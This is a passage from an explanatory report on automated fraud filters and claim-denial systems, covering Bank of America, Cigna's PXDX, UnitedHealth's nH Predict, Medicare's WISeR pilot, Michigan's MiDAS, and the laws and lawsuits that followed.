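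Wells Fargo had already begun using lesser restraints, such as holding only the suspicious deposit, before the CFPB issued its order. The order required the bank to use them whenever they were reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. The bank was paying affected customers more than $160 million, with a minimum of $150 for each customer or group of joint owners. PYMNTS's *CFPB Terminates 2022 Consent Order Against Wells Fargo* reports that the CFPB ended the order in January 2025, so it no longer binds the bank.

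### Bank of America's fraud filter

Bank of America used a filter to assess customers' reports of theft. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 12 US states paid unemployment and other benefits on prepaid debit cards issued by the bank. When a cardholder reports a payment they did not make, federal law requires the bank to investigate, normally within ten business days.

Until September 2020, Bank of America's investigators might check a cardholder's report by comparing the location of the payment with where the cardholder lived, looking at cash machine footage, or contacting the cardholder. Reports then surged, and from September 28, according to the CFPB's order against the bank, it ran each one through a filter with three indicators of fraud. If a report met any of them, the bank automatically decided that no error had occurred and, for most of the period, froze the card account. In an internal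 presentation that month, the bank acknowledged that determining whether a case was fraudulent required a detailed review of the account, "which given the volume, is unmanageable."

The bank used the filter to reject about 188,000 reports from more than 100,000 people without further investigation. It also applied the filter to more than 11,000 reports from California that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back. Cardholders went weeks or months without their benefits. Some missed phone and utility payments, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the loss of their cars.

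Getting a decision reversed was extremely difficult. The bank's first notices to Californians did not mention that it had frozen their accounts. Californians who wanted to regain access generally had to prove their identity to the state's employment department, which in August 2020 was answering and resolving only 1 percent of its calls. The bank made an exception only for people whose complaints of hardship reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. Cardholders calling to report a theft waited an average of nearly two hours in May and June 2020, and more than an hour that autumn.

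In March 2021 the bank replaced freezes with blocks, which customers could remove by proving their identity directly to the bank. Until June 8, it kept rejecting reports based on the filter alone. KALW's *Federal Judge Requires Bank Of America To Stop Freezing Some Unemployment Benefit* (2021) reported that by then a federal judge had required the bank to have more proof of fraud before freezing an account. *Federal Court Certifies Five California Classes in Pandemic Unemployment Benefits Case*, by Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy, a law firm representing the cardholders, adds that the injunction made the bank reopen the claims it had denied through the filter.

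The CFPB's order prohibited the bank from rejecting a report or freezing one of these accounts solely because of an automated filter. Investigators had to consider all the relevant information, and the bank had to let customers prove their identity at a branch. It also had to repay the disputed money, add a lump sum for the harm caused by the delay, and let people with larger losses apply for more. The bank paid the CFPB a $100 million penalty. A second regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), fined it another $125 million, according to the CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A* (2022).

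The bank was facing a real wave of crime. In court filings quoted in American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*, it described "perhaps the largest epidemic of consumer financial fraud in U.S. history" and argued that nobody could reliably separate honest cardholders from criminals. It also said it had fully repaid everyone in the lawsuit. These are good reasons for caution in paying claims, but not for ignoring evidence such as camera footage, which was one of the few ways to tell the two groups apart.

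The OCC ended its own order in June 2026 (Hill, 2026, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*), but the dispute with cardholders continues. In August 2026 a federal court refused to dismiss the main claims of more than 100,000 Californians, according to *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026), published by Altshuler Berzon, another of the cardholders' law firms. The court left it to a trial to decide whether the bank had acted with malice or oppression when it introduced the filter.

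### When the customer has the last word

Bank of America's customers were trying to correct its records, and customers are often the best people to do it. If a bank declines an unusual purchase and texts the cardholder to ask whether it was genuine, one reply can settle a question that might take an analyst ten minutes to investigate. This check works against a thief who has the card number but not the phone. It doesn't help cardholders who miss the message, and a bank that treats silence as proof of fraud will wrongly block some of them.

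A customer's confirmation shows only who is making the payment. In many scams, criminals persuade the account holder to send the money, so the customer truthfully confirms a payment that the bank is right to doubt. According to Fintech News Singapore, nearly four in five scam cases in Singapore in the first half of 2025 involved victims who transferred the money themselves. Some victims still believe the scammer after the bank or the police explain the evidence. The bank then has to decide how far it may go to stop customers from spending their own money.

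A warning leaves the decision with the customer. In Singapore, banks flag likely victims and the police send them text messages. Fintech News Singapore reports that the messages reached more than 14,200 people in the first half of 2025 and helped avert S$145 million in losses, or about S$10,000 per person. The estimate of averted losses is rough, since nobody can observe what those people would have lost without a message, and some would have become suspicious anyway. Warnings cost little to send and a mistaken one does little harm, so a bank can send them on fairly weak evidence.

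Delaying a payment gives analysts time to investigate and gives the customer time to talk to someone other than the scammer. As in the Pix simulation, the delay is much more useful when analysts are on shift. But a customer who still believes the scammer when the delay ends can insist on the payment again.

Singapore has gone further and, since July 2025, has let police order banks to restrict a likely victim's accounts. An order can stop transfers, cash withdrawals and borrowing. The Star's *Tough love to protect scam victims* (2024) says the proposal was aimed at people who insist they are not being scammed despite the evidence. The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025) reports that police consider, among other things, whether the person has already sent money to the scammer and is still in contact with them.

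The police may use an order only as a last resort. According to The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*, an order lasts up to 30 days and the police can renew it five times, for about six months in all. The customer can still withdraw money for daily living expenses. The government's examples included a 64-year-old woman who lost S$400,000 to a supposed lover.

The police have rarely used the power. They had issued 12 orders by February 15, 2026, and lifted one of them, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Persuasion may usually work, or the police may learn about many victims too late, but we can't tell which from the number of orders alone.

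Scam losses in Singapore fell from S$1.1 billion in 2024 to S$913.1 million in 2025 (The Star, *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025*, 2026). Restriction orders can explain very little of this fall of nearly S$200 million. Even if each of the 12 orders had saved a victim S$400,000, the total would have been less than S$5 million. In the first half of 2026, losses were 17.9 percent lower than a year earlier. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) credits several measures, including directives to Apple, Google and Meta against impersonation and faster disruption of scam websites.

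Scammers also adapt to bank controls. The Star reports at least 131 cases in 2025 in which victims handed over gold bars, which are harder for the authorities to track than bank transfers. A bank would see only the purchase of the gold, perhaps from a legitimate dealer.

| Response | Who decides in the end | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Customer | Singapore police credit messages with helping avert S$145 million in six months | The customer can ignore it |
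| Delay | Customer, unless the bank refuses the payment | Simulated Pix queues: timely staffing greatly reduced expired alerts | The customer may still believe the scammer afterwards |
| Restriction order | Police | 12 orders in about seven months; no measured effect on losses | It takes away an adult's control of their money |

These responses make the most sense in order of severity, with stronger evidence required at each step. The same principle applies within a restriction order. A member of Singapore's parliament asked the government about allowing transaction limits or regular bill payments, so that victims would not have to apply for each withdrawal. A later bill, which the Ministry of Home Affairs presented in parliament, targets the scammer's side of the transfer by adding orders intended to disable suspected scam accounts early. These orders avoid overruling the victim, but a mistaken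 one could harm an innocent account holder much as Wells Fargo's freezes did.

### AI agents and the work left for analysts

Some banks and software suppliers now have AI agents review alerts first. These agents can search records, compare a payment with the customer's history and write a recommendation. An agent may prepare the case for an analyst or close it without one. The difference matters because an analyst can correct a bad summary but will probably never see an alert that the agent has closed.

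Bank of America adopted its filter because it considered detailed reviews unmanageable at that volume. Software agents could remove part of this problem, since they can read a whole file and make detailed reviews much cheaper. An agent that examined the cardholder's history and past locations would use far more of the evidence than a filter with three indicators. It could still make the same mistake about thousands of people at once, so customers would still need to reach someone with the power to reverse its decision.

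Closing alerts automatically also raises the share of fraud among the alerts that analysts review. In the earlier example, 800 of 5,795 daily alerts were frauds. If an agent correctly closed 70 percent of the false alarms and wrongly closed 3 percent of the frauds, about 2,275 alerts would remain, and the share that were fraudulent would rise from 14 to 34 percent. The bank would need 38 analysts instead of 97. But in the retailer's experiments, analysts declined similar shares of orders whether 15 or 50 percent were fraudulent. The bank's analysts may therefore continue to decline alerts at their old rate and approve too many frauds, unless the bank tells them how the share of fraud has changed and gives them feedback on their results.

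In this example, the agent also misses 24 frauds a day among the roughly 3,500 alerts it closes. An analyst who checked 100 of these alerts at random each day would find about two frauds every three days, so it would take weeks to measure the agent's error rate with any precision. The audit works best if the analyst decides before seeing the agent's recommendation, because a fluent written summary could encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Analysts would also handle cases that the records cannot settle, including those in which they call a customer who insists that nothing is wrong.

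## Reviewing denials of health insurance claims

A doctor who reviews health insurance claims can usually find the facts needed to settle a case in the patient's medical record, while a fraud analyst often lacks such facts. Many US states require insurers to have a doctor review a claim before denying it on medical grounds. The doctor then signs the denial letter, but can sign it without opening the patient's record.

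### Cigna's PXDX system

In the fall of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test for persistent bone pain, which confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary." A Cigna medical director, one of the doctors the company employs to review claims, signed the denial letter. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that she had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

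These denials came from a system called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna drew up a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it would cover each one. Software checked every claim in the system against the list and turned down those that did not match. A medical director then signed the denials in batches, without seeing any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

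Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 denials over two months, or 1.2 seconds on each. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 70 doctors for the same period. The doctors had to sign every denial, but they had no information that would have given them a reason to disagree.

The system saved money only because nobody opened the files. Normally a nurse screens a claim and a medical director reviews it, and former executives said that processing a denial this way can cost a few hundred dollars. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led the work on PXDX, said that paying cheaper claims had cost Cigna less than reviewing them. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a test for nerve damage to the list would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, and it added the test. Reviewing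 those claims individually could easily have cost more than it saved.

Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5 percent would do so after a PXDX denial, which would leave at least 95 percent of the denials in place, including any mistaken ones among them. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

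Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said that the system speeds up payment by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that these reviews take place after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. It declined to answer further questions. The figures for volume and speed come from Cigna's documents, while the account of how doctors signed comes from former employees, most of them anonymous. Muney, who defended the system, said on the record that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. ProPublica could not establish how many claims PXDX approved, so the share it denied is not known outside the company.

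### nH Predict and the 1 percent target

Even a reviewer who reads the whole file can have little freedom to disagree with the software. This is the complaint about nH Predict, a tool that estimates what care a patient will need after leaving the hospital, including how many days in rehabilitation. Its developer, naviHealth, has belonged to UnitedHealth since 2020. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* relays an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the number of days the tool projected.

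For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, staff who met it could barely depart from the projection. If it applied to the average across many patients, they could give one patient three more days only by cutting a total of three days from other patients' stays. Either way, staff would have had a strong reason to treat the projection as an instruction.

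UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides anything. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, published by Becker's, quotes a spokesperson for UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum, who called the tool "a guide" that informs families and caregivers about the help a patient may need. The spokesperson said coverage decisions follow federal criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. This and STAT's report could both be true, because a tool may have no formal part in a decision while managers judge their staff by how closely the decisions match its output.

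### Where the two lawsuits stand

Patients have sued both companies in proposed class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. Neither court has yet decided whether the company's reviews were unlawful.

The families of two deceased patients brought the UnitedHealth case in 2023. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for people covered by Medicare, the federal program mainly for those aged 65 and over. The families allege that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in violation of the patients' insurance agreements, according to the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. The court has let the suit continue and refused UnitedHealth's request to split discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, into stages.

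In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had asked about, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. These include internal records on whether the company designed its AI tool to override doctors' clinical judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The order lets the plaintiffs seek evidence for their allegation but does not decide whether it is true. In August, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defense. According to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the defense concerns one of the plaintiffs' measures of damages, the extra premium that members allegedly paid for coverage they did not get.

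The plaintiffs in the Cigna case, filed in California in July 2023, allege that the insurer used PXDX to deny claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). Cigna called the suit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services goes through PXDX, according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. The judge later accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs had no standing to sue over PXDX. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* describes what remained of the case as a narrow opening.

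That ruling points to a difficulty for patients, who can sue over a system without knowing whether it handled their claim. A letter signed by a doctor may look the same whether the doctor studied the case or clicked through a batch. Another plaintiff left the Cigna case in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of August 12, and the case now has two named plaintiffs. A second *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed later that month, records that Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Cigna's witnesses will testify once for both this case and a similar class action in Connecticut.

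### The Labor Department's bulk-denial case

The federal government has concluded one case about mass denials, without a trial. UMR, another UnitedHealth subsidiary, processes claims for employers that pay for their workers' health care directly. In July 2023, the US Department of Labor sued UMR over denials of emergency room and urinary drug screening claims in at least 2,136 employer plans.

UMR should have checked whether each drug screen was medically necessary. Instead, according to the complaint quoted in the Star Tribune's *UnitedHealth paying $20.25M to settle lawsuit alleging improper denial*, it "applied no standard and simply denied all the claims." Healthcare Dive reports allegations that this lasted from 2015 to 2018 and that UMR changed its policy only after finding that 98 percent of these denials from emergency rooms had been overturned on appeal. For emergency visits, the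 department said, UMR relied on lists of diagnoses. The law required it to consider how the patient's symptoms would have seemed to a sensible person without medical training. For example, it is reasonable to go to the emergency room with chest pain, even if the cause turns out to be indigestion.

UMR agreed in February 2025 to pay at least $20.25 million to settle the lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Settles With Labor Department for $20 Million* (2025) reports that patients with covered drug screening claims would get $68.85 each, or more with proper documentation, and that UMR would reprocess the emergency claims. The company said the settlement concerned "administrative processes that are no longer in place," according to InsuranceNewsNet's *UnitedHealth paying $20.25M to settle lawsuit alleging improper denial*. Because of the settlement, the allegations never went to trial.

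KFF notes that the allegations did not necessarily involve AI. An insurer can deny claims in bulk without sophisticated software, and a law that covers only AI may not apply to a simple instruction to refuse every claim with a certain code.

### Federal and state rules

The main federal rule on algorithms in health coverage applies to Medicare Advantage. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issued it in 2023, and it took effect in 2024. Insurers may use AI to assist, but they may not decide medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances. A health care professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) points out that the federal rules do not require plans to have a process for ensuring that they meet these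 standards.

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional can deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. According to KFF, California insurers must also periodically assess and revise their AI tools to keep them accurate.

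Texas, Arizona, Nebraska, Connecticut and Maryland also passed laws before 2026, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). The table lists the laws that states added in 2026, based on that source and *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026). Two of them concern downcoding, in which an insurer replaces the billing code on a claim with one that pays less.

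| State | In force from | Main requirement for insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | June 1, 2026 | Report denials every quarter and disclose whether software played a part |
| Washington | June 11, 2026 | Do not rely solely on AI to deny, delay or limit care; only a qualified professional may deny |
| Indiana | July 1, 2026 | Do not use AI as the sole basis for downcoding without a professional's review of the medical record |
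| Iowa | July 1, 2026 | AI may do the first review but may not be the sole basis for a denial or delay |
| Alabama | October 1, 2026 | Base decisions that use AI on the patient's history and circumstances |
| Colorado | January 1, 2027 | Have a qualified professional review a medical necessity denial before it goes out |
| Georgia | January 1, 2027 | Have a licensed provider review and approve every denial |
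| Utah | January 1, 2027 | Disclose the use of AI; reviewers must use independent medical judgment |
| Illinois | January 1, 2028 | Have a person review every downcoding decision |

### Three wordings and a reviewer who signs in seconds

These laws are all meant to keep a person in charge of denying claims, but they would have different effects on a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds.

A ban on using AI as the "sole basis" for a denial is the easiest to satisfy, because the insurer can argue that the decision had two bases, the software's output and the doctor's approval. Washington and Iowa also require a qualified person to make the final decision. This is a stronger safeguard, but a court would still have to decide whether clicking to approve a denial counts as making the decision. Indiana's wording is tighter because it mentions review of the patient's medical record, and an insurer's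 computer logs should show whether anyone opened the record.

The Medicare Advantage rule and Alabama's law both require attention to "individual circumstances." That requirement would rule out PXDX as ProPublica described it, because the software compared codes and the doctor saw nothing else. But newer software can read a patient's entire record and write a denial that refers to it in detail. An insurer could then say that the decision took account of the individual, even if the doctor signed it immediately. The Medicare rule still requires a professional to review that denial, but it leaves open how much work a review involves.

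Utah's law comes closest to addressing the real concern. It requires professionals to base denials on their independent medical judgment, "separate from and not dictated by AI recommendations," as Silverboard and colleagues summarize it. The doctor who signs denials in batches clearly fails this test, because nobody can form a medical judgment about a file in 1.2 seconds. It is much harder to assess a doctor who spends five minutes on a case, reads the software's summary and agrees with it. Mello and colleagues worry that such summaries give reviewers preconceptions about the right answer. A regulator could check how long doctors spend on each case, which documents they open and how often they disagree with the software. A target like the one STAT reported at UnitedHealth would be good evidence that their judgment was not independent.

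The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 246* (2026), as the state senate amended it, would require the signature of a physician "who personally reviewed the medical record." If software had materially contributed to a denial, the law would presume the denial invalid unless the insurer showed that someone had reached it independently through documented clinical judgment. This would put the burden of proof on the insurer, which holds the records. It could also discourage insurers from using helpful software, because a doctor who had seen the software's output would struggle to prove that it had no influence.

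The kind of decision a law covers can matter more than its wording. Washington's rules apply to prior authorization, whereas Cigna says its PXDX reviews happen after treatment. A strict standard for prior authorization would not have helped van Terheyden. The definition of AI also matters, since PXDX was essentially a list of matching codes. KFF quotes an Illinois law that bars insurers from relying only on an "algorithmic automated process" for medical necessity denials, a phrase that covers a list of codes more clearly than "artificial intelligence" does.

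### Plans that state law does not reach

Many Americans with employer coverage get no protection from these state laws. Most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, in which the employer pays medical bills from its own money and hires a company such as UMR to process the claims. The federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) of 1974 exempts private employers' self-funded plans from most state insurance law. KFF says that ERISA would probably override state rules on AI in claims review as well. Workers may not know which rules apply to them, because their insurance card may carry a well-known insurer's name whether or not the plan is self-funded.

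ERISA, a federal law, entitles these workers to a "full and fair" review of their claims, but the Labor Department has not explained what that means when software does part of the review. The law also requires those who run a plan to act in its members' interest and to monitor the companies they hire. According to KFF, courts have rarely applied this duty to health plans, and members have not yet won a case with it. The *Consent Order and Judgment* (2025) shows that the department relied on the same duty against UMR, so for now a government lawsuit looks more promising than a private one.

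Congress could also override state AI laws directly. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried and failed to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to restrict state AI laws and created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. The administration has since asked Congress to replace "cumbersome" state AI laws with national standards, while leaving states free to enforce general laws on fraud and consumer protection. As of May 2026, Congress had not passed such a law, and KFF considered it unclear whether state rules on insurance claims would survive if it did. A rule that requires a doctor's judgment for every denial, whatever tool the insurer uses, seems less likely to be overridden than one that singles out AI.

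### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a large test of AI-assisted prior authorization. Doctors in traditional Medicare, where the government pays the bills itself, had rarely needed permission before treating a patient. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, they need it for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS chose procedures it considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections for back pain. Six technology companies handle the requests, and a human clinician must review every denial.

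The companies employ the clinicians who are supposed to catch wrongful denials, and they earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports two safeguards: a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and poor quality scores reduce its pay. EFF, a digital rights group that sued CMS for its records, found that low scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent. If one in ten patients with a wrongful denial appeals and wins, the company keeps 90 percent of what it would otherwise earn from wrongful denials, or 81 percent after the largest quality penalty.

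The start was chaotic. CMS expected answers within three days, but one request went unanswered for 83 days, according to its records. In early February, the New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters by late February, according to CMS. It said the problems were technical and did not affect clinical review. Two of the companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, which handles Washington, denied more requests than it approved. CMS wrote to Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and denial patterns that raised questions.

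Senator Cantwell's office published figures from the University of Washington's medical system, where approvals that used to take one to three days were taking 15 to 20 days in April. Almost 100 patients there were waiting for steroid injections. Cantwell opposes the program, and the figures come from its early months in the state with the most troubled record. They may not represent the other five states. The letters and complaints also do not show how many patients missed care they needed.

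The best evidence so far on how the pilot affected treatment comes from a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the medical journal JAMA, which compared health records from the six pilot states with those from elsewhere. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that in the first half of the year, patients in the pilot states had 15 percent fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other targeted services.

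Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the unadjusted figures:

| Services | Change in pilot states | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −7% | +14% |
| Other WISeR services | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for WISeR but not included | −2% | +5% |

If something other than the program had reduced treatment in the pilot states, the services in the last row should probably have fallen sharply too, but the difference between the two groups of states was not statistically significant. The data also include patients outside Medicare, so if the program left their care unchanged, the drop among Medicare patients was larger than the study's figures.

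The study does not show how much of the drop came from denials. Some doctors may have stopped asking, and some approved patients were probably still waiting. The gap between the pilot states and the rest narrowed in the second three months, possibly because the companies reduced delays or because doctors learned how to get requests approved. Neprash said that the key unanswered question is "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary." Answering it would require examining the records of patients who went without treatment and following what happened to them.

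WISeR's future is uncertain. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. It also found that CMS should have sent the document to Congress before the program began. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee approved a spending bill that would have defunded the program, but the bill stalled. The temporary law now funding the government expires on December 11, 2026.

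### The case for automatic approval

The same pilot offers some support for automation. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62 percent of requests in Texas are approved on first submission. Cohere Health, the company in charge there, says most approved requests get an answer the same day. Texas Medicine Today's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* quotes the company as saying that it approves most online requests in real time. Requiring a doctor to confirm obvious approvals would make patients in pain wait longer without benefiting them.

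After physician review, the Texas approval rate rises to 84 percent, which means more than half of the 38 percent of requests not approved at first were approved later. Cohere supplied these figures, and some of the change may reflect missing paperwork that doctors sent in afterwards. Even so, the figures suggest that these reviewers often reach a different answer from the initial one, unlike the reviewers at Cigna who signed denials in batches.

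Mello and colleagues argue that prior authorization suits a division of labor between software and human reviewers because insurers approve most requests. Software can pull the relevant facts from a health record, compare them with the coverage rules and approve the clear cases, leaving reviewers more time for the difficult ones. It can also help a doctor's office submit a complete request or write an appeal. The existing process sets a poor standard, since human reviewers make many mistakes and Medicare Advantage insurers reverse most of the denials that patients appeal.

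Software is also more consistent than a group of reviewers, who may disagree about the same file. Consistency is valuable when the rule is right, because two patients with the same condition should get the same answer regardless of when their requests arrive. But a consistent system also repeats its mistakes. If PXDX rejected a vitamin D test because the patient had no diagnosis yet, it would reject the test for every patient whose doctor ordered it to make a diagnosis. Muney defended PXDX by arguing that unneeded care is expensive and sometimes harmful, and that doctors' reviews add to the cost of medicine. That is a fair argument for having a list, but it doesn't show that the list is right about a particular patient.

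All this favors letting software approve claims on its own but never deny them. Some procedures carry medical risks, though, and may be unnecessary, so the insurer should leave decisions about those to a doctor. Mello and colleagues would require insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess the rest without an AI summary of the file or an AI recommendation to deny, even if insurers saved less time that way.

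## Fraud flags on property, motor and unemployment insurance claims

Property and motor insurers generally sort claims as they arrive. Software pays the simple ones, and adjusters assess those that involve larger sums or unclear damage. If a model or an employee flags a claim as suspicious, it goes to investigators, who often work in a separate unit.

Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes how the German insurer handles simple, high-volume claims. The customer uploads documents such as an invoice, and software reads them, checks details such as the date and policy number, and compares them with the policy. If the result is uncertain, the software passes the claim to a person. In 2025, Allianz's German pet insurance business processed 49.7 percent of its claims fully automatically, and customers with simple claims got their money within hours.

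A fraud flag usually takes a claim off this fast route. The flag does not itself reject the claim, and the investigator may well clear it. Until then, an honest customer may have to find old receipts, answer the same questions several times and live with a damaged roof. Knowing that a claim was flagged can also lead the investigator to see an ordinary gap in the paperwork as evidence of fraud.

Fraud software can flag honest claims more often in one neighborhood than in another, and checking an insurer's denials will not reveal this harm. Suppose it flags 2 percent of honest claims in one neighborhood and 4 percent in a second, and investigators eventually clear every flagged claim. No one is wrongly denied, but honest people in the second neighborhood are twice as likely to be investigated.

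### Michigan's MiDAS system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud in unemployment claims. According to the news outlet Bridge Michigan, the system's designers meant it to operate without human oversight.

Plaintiffs in a federal lawsuit described how MiDAS worked. The software looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. If an employer reported a worker's earnings for a three-month quarter, the software could spread them evenly over every week. A person who lost a job halfway through the quarter then appeared to have earned wages and drawn benefits at the same time. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. If the software received no answer within ten days, it could record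 a finding of fraud.

The agency then demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty, which under state law at the time could be four times the overpayment. It could collect by taking wages and tax refunds.

Between late 2013 and mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state had reviewed some of them and found 93 percent of the accusations wrong. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reported that the state auditor had earlier put the error rate at 92 percent, because only 8 percent of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. Appeals are a weak basis for an error rate because innocent people have more reason to appeal, so the state's review of its own cases is better evidence.

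In 2017 the agency reported the results of a larger review. The software had made about 40,000 fraud findings without staff involvement, and 85 percent of them were wrong. Staff had taken part in about 22,600 others, of which 44 percent, or nearly 10,000, were wrong.

The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so staff may not have caused the lower error rate. Even if they did, they left about half of the errors uncorrected.

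### What the staff could see and change

The agency's figure for staff includes any case with some human involvement, whether an employee only forwarded a form or weighed the evidence and decided. The difference matters because an employee who saw only a mismatch in earnings and an unanswered questionnaire had the same evidence as the software, and it pointed to fraud. To discover the mistake, the employee would have needed week-by-week payroll records from the claimant's employer or a conversation with the claimant. They would also have needed the authority to drop the accusation if the facts remained unclear.

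Two cases in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) show how hard it was for claimants to get that kind of attention. Grant Bauserman collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and told him he owed $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website. The agency forwarded his protest for a hearing, but the hearing office sent it back. In June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. It reviewed the information he had submitted only after that, and concluded that he had been entitled to the benefits. It canceled the finding in September 2015, almost ten months after the accusation, and returned his money.

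Teddy Broe did not know he had anything to protest because the agency had sent its notices to an online account he had stopped checking when his benefits ended. By the time he wrote to the agency in April 2015, it was demanding more than $8,000. It took his tax refunds in May and at first rejected his appeal as too late, then reconsidered and decided in his favor that November. According to Open Minds, the state auditor found in 2016 that in 2014 the agency had failed to properly notify people it accused of fraud.

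Both men eventually reached someone who could correct the error, but the agency had already taken their money. A rule against collecting while a protest is open would have protected Bauserman but not Broe, who needed the agency to confirm he had received the accusation before it acted on his failure to respond.

In July 2022 the state's supreme court ruled, four to three, that the plaintiffs could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. Two of the dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have applied an older test that sometimes allows damages, but would have denied them in this case. The court did not decide whether the allegations were true. The state agreed that October to pay $20 million to settle the case. It had already agreed in 2017 to broad reforms of the system, and it later chose the consulting firm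 Deloitte to build a replacement for $78 million, Bridge Michigan reports.

The agency's later experience shows the opposite danger, that cases wait too long for a decision. It faced serious fraud during the pandemic. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) reports charges against 162 people, 90 convictions and more than $90 million recovered. But in December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations, and according to a state audit described by Michigan Capitol Confidential, it had made no payments in nearly 80 percent of them, or roughly 640,000 cases. The audit figures do not show how many of these claims were honest, but anyone with an honest claim went without benefits while the agency decided.

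### Huskey v. State Farm

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner near Chicago, sued the insurer State Farm in Illinois in December 2022. Her complaint, *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, alleges that software State Farm used to predict fraud was biased against Black customers, and that they therefore faced more obstacles when they made a claim. The complaint relies on a survey of about 800 Black and white homeowners. A second homeowner later joined the suit.

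The proposed class consists of Black policyholders in certain states who had to submit extra paperwork, dealt with State Farm's claims staff at least three times, or waited more than a month for a result. They would not have to show that State Farm refused to pay. In a statement carried by Courthouse News, the company said it treats all customers fairly and is "dedicated to paying what we owe, promptly and courteously."

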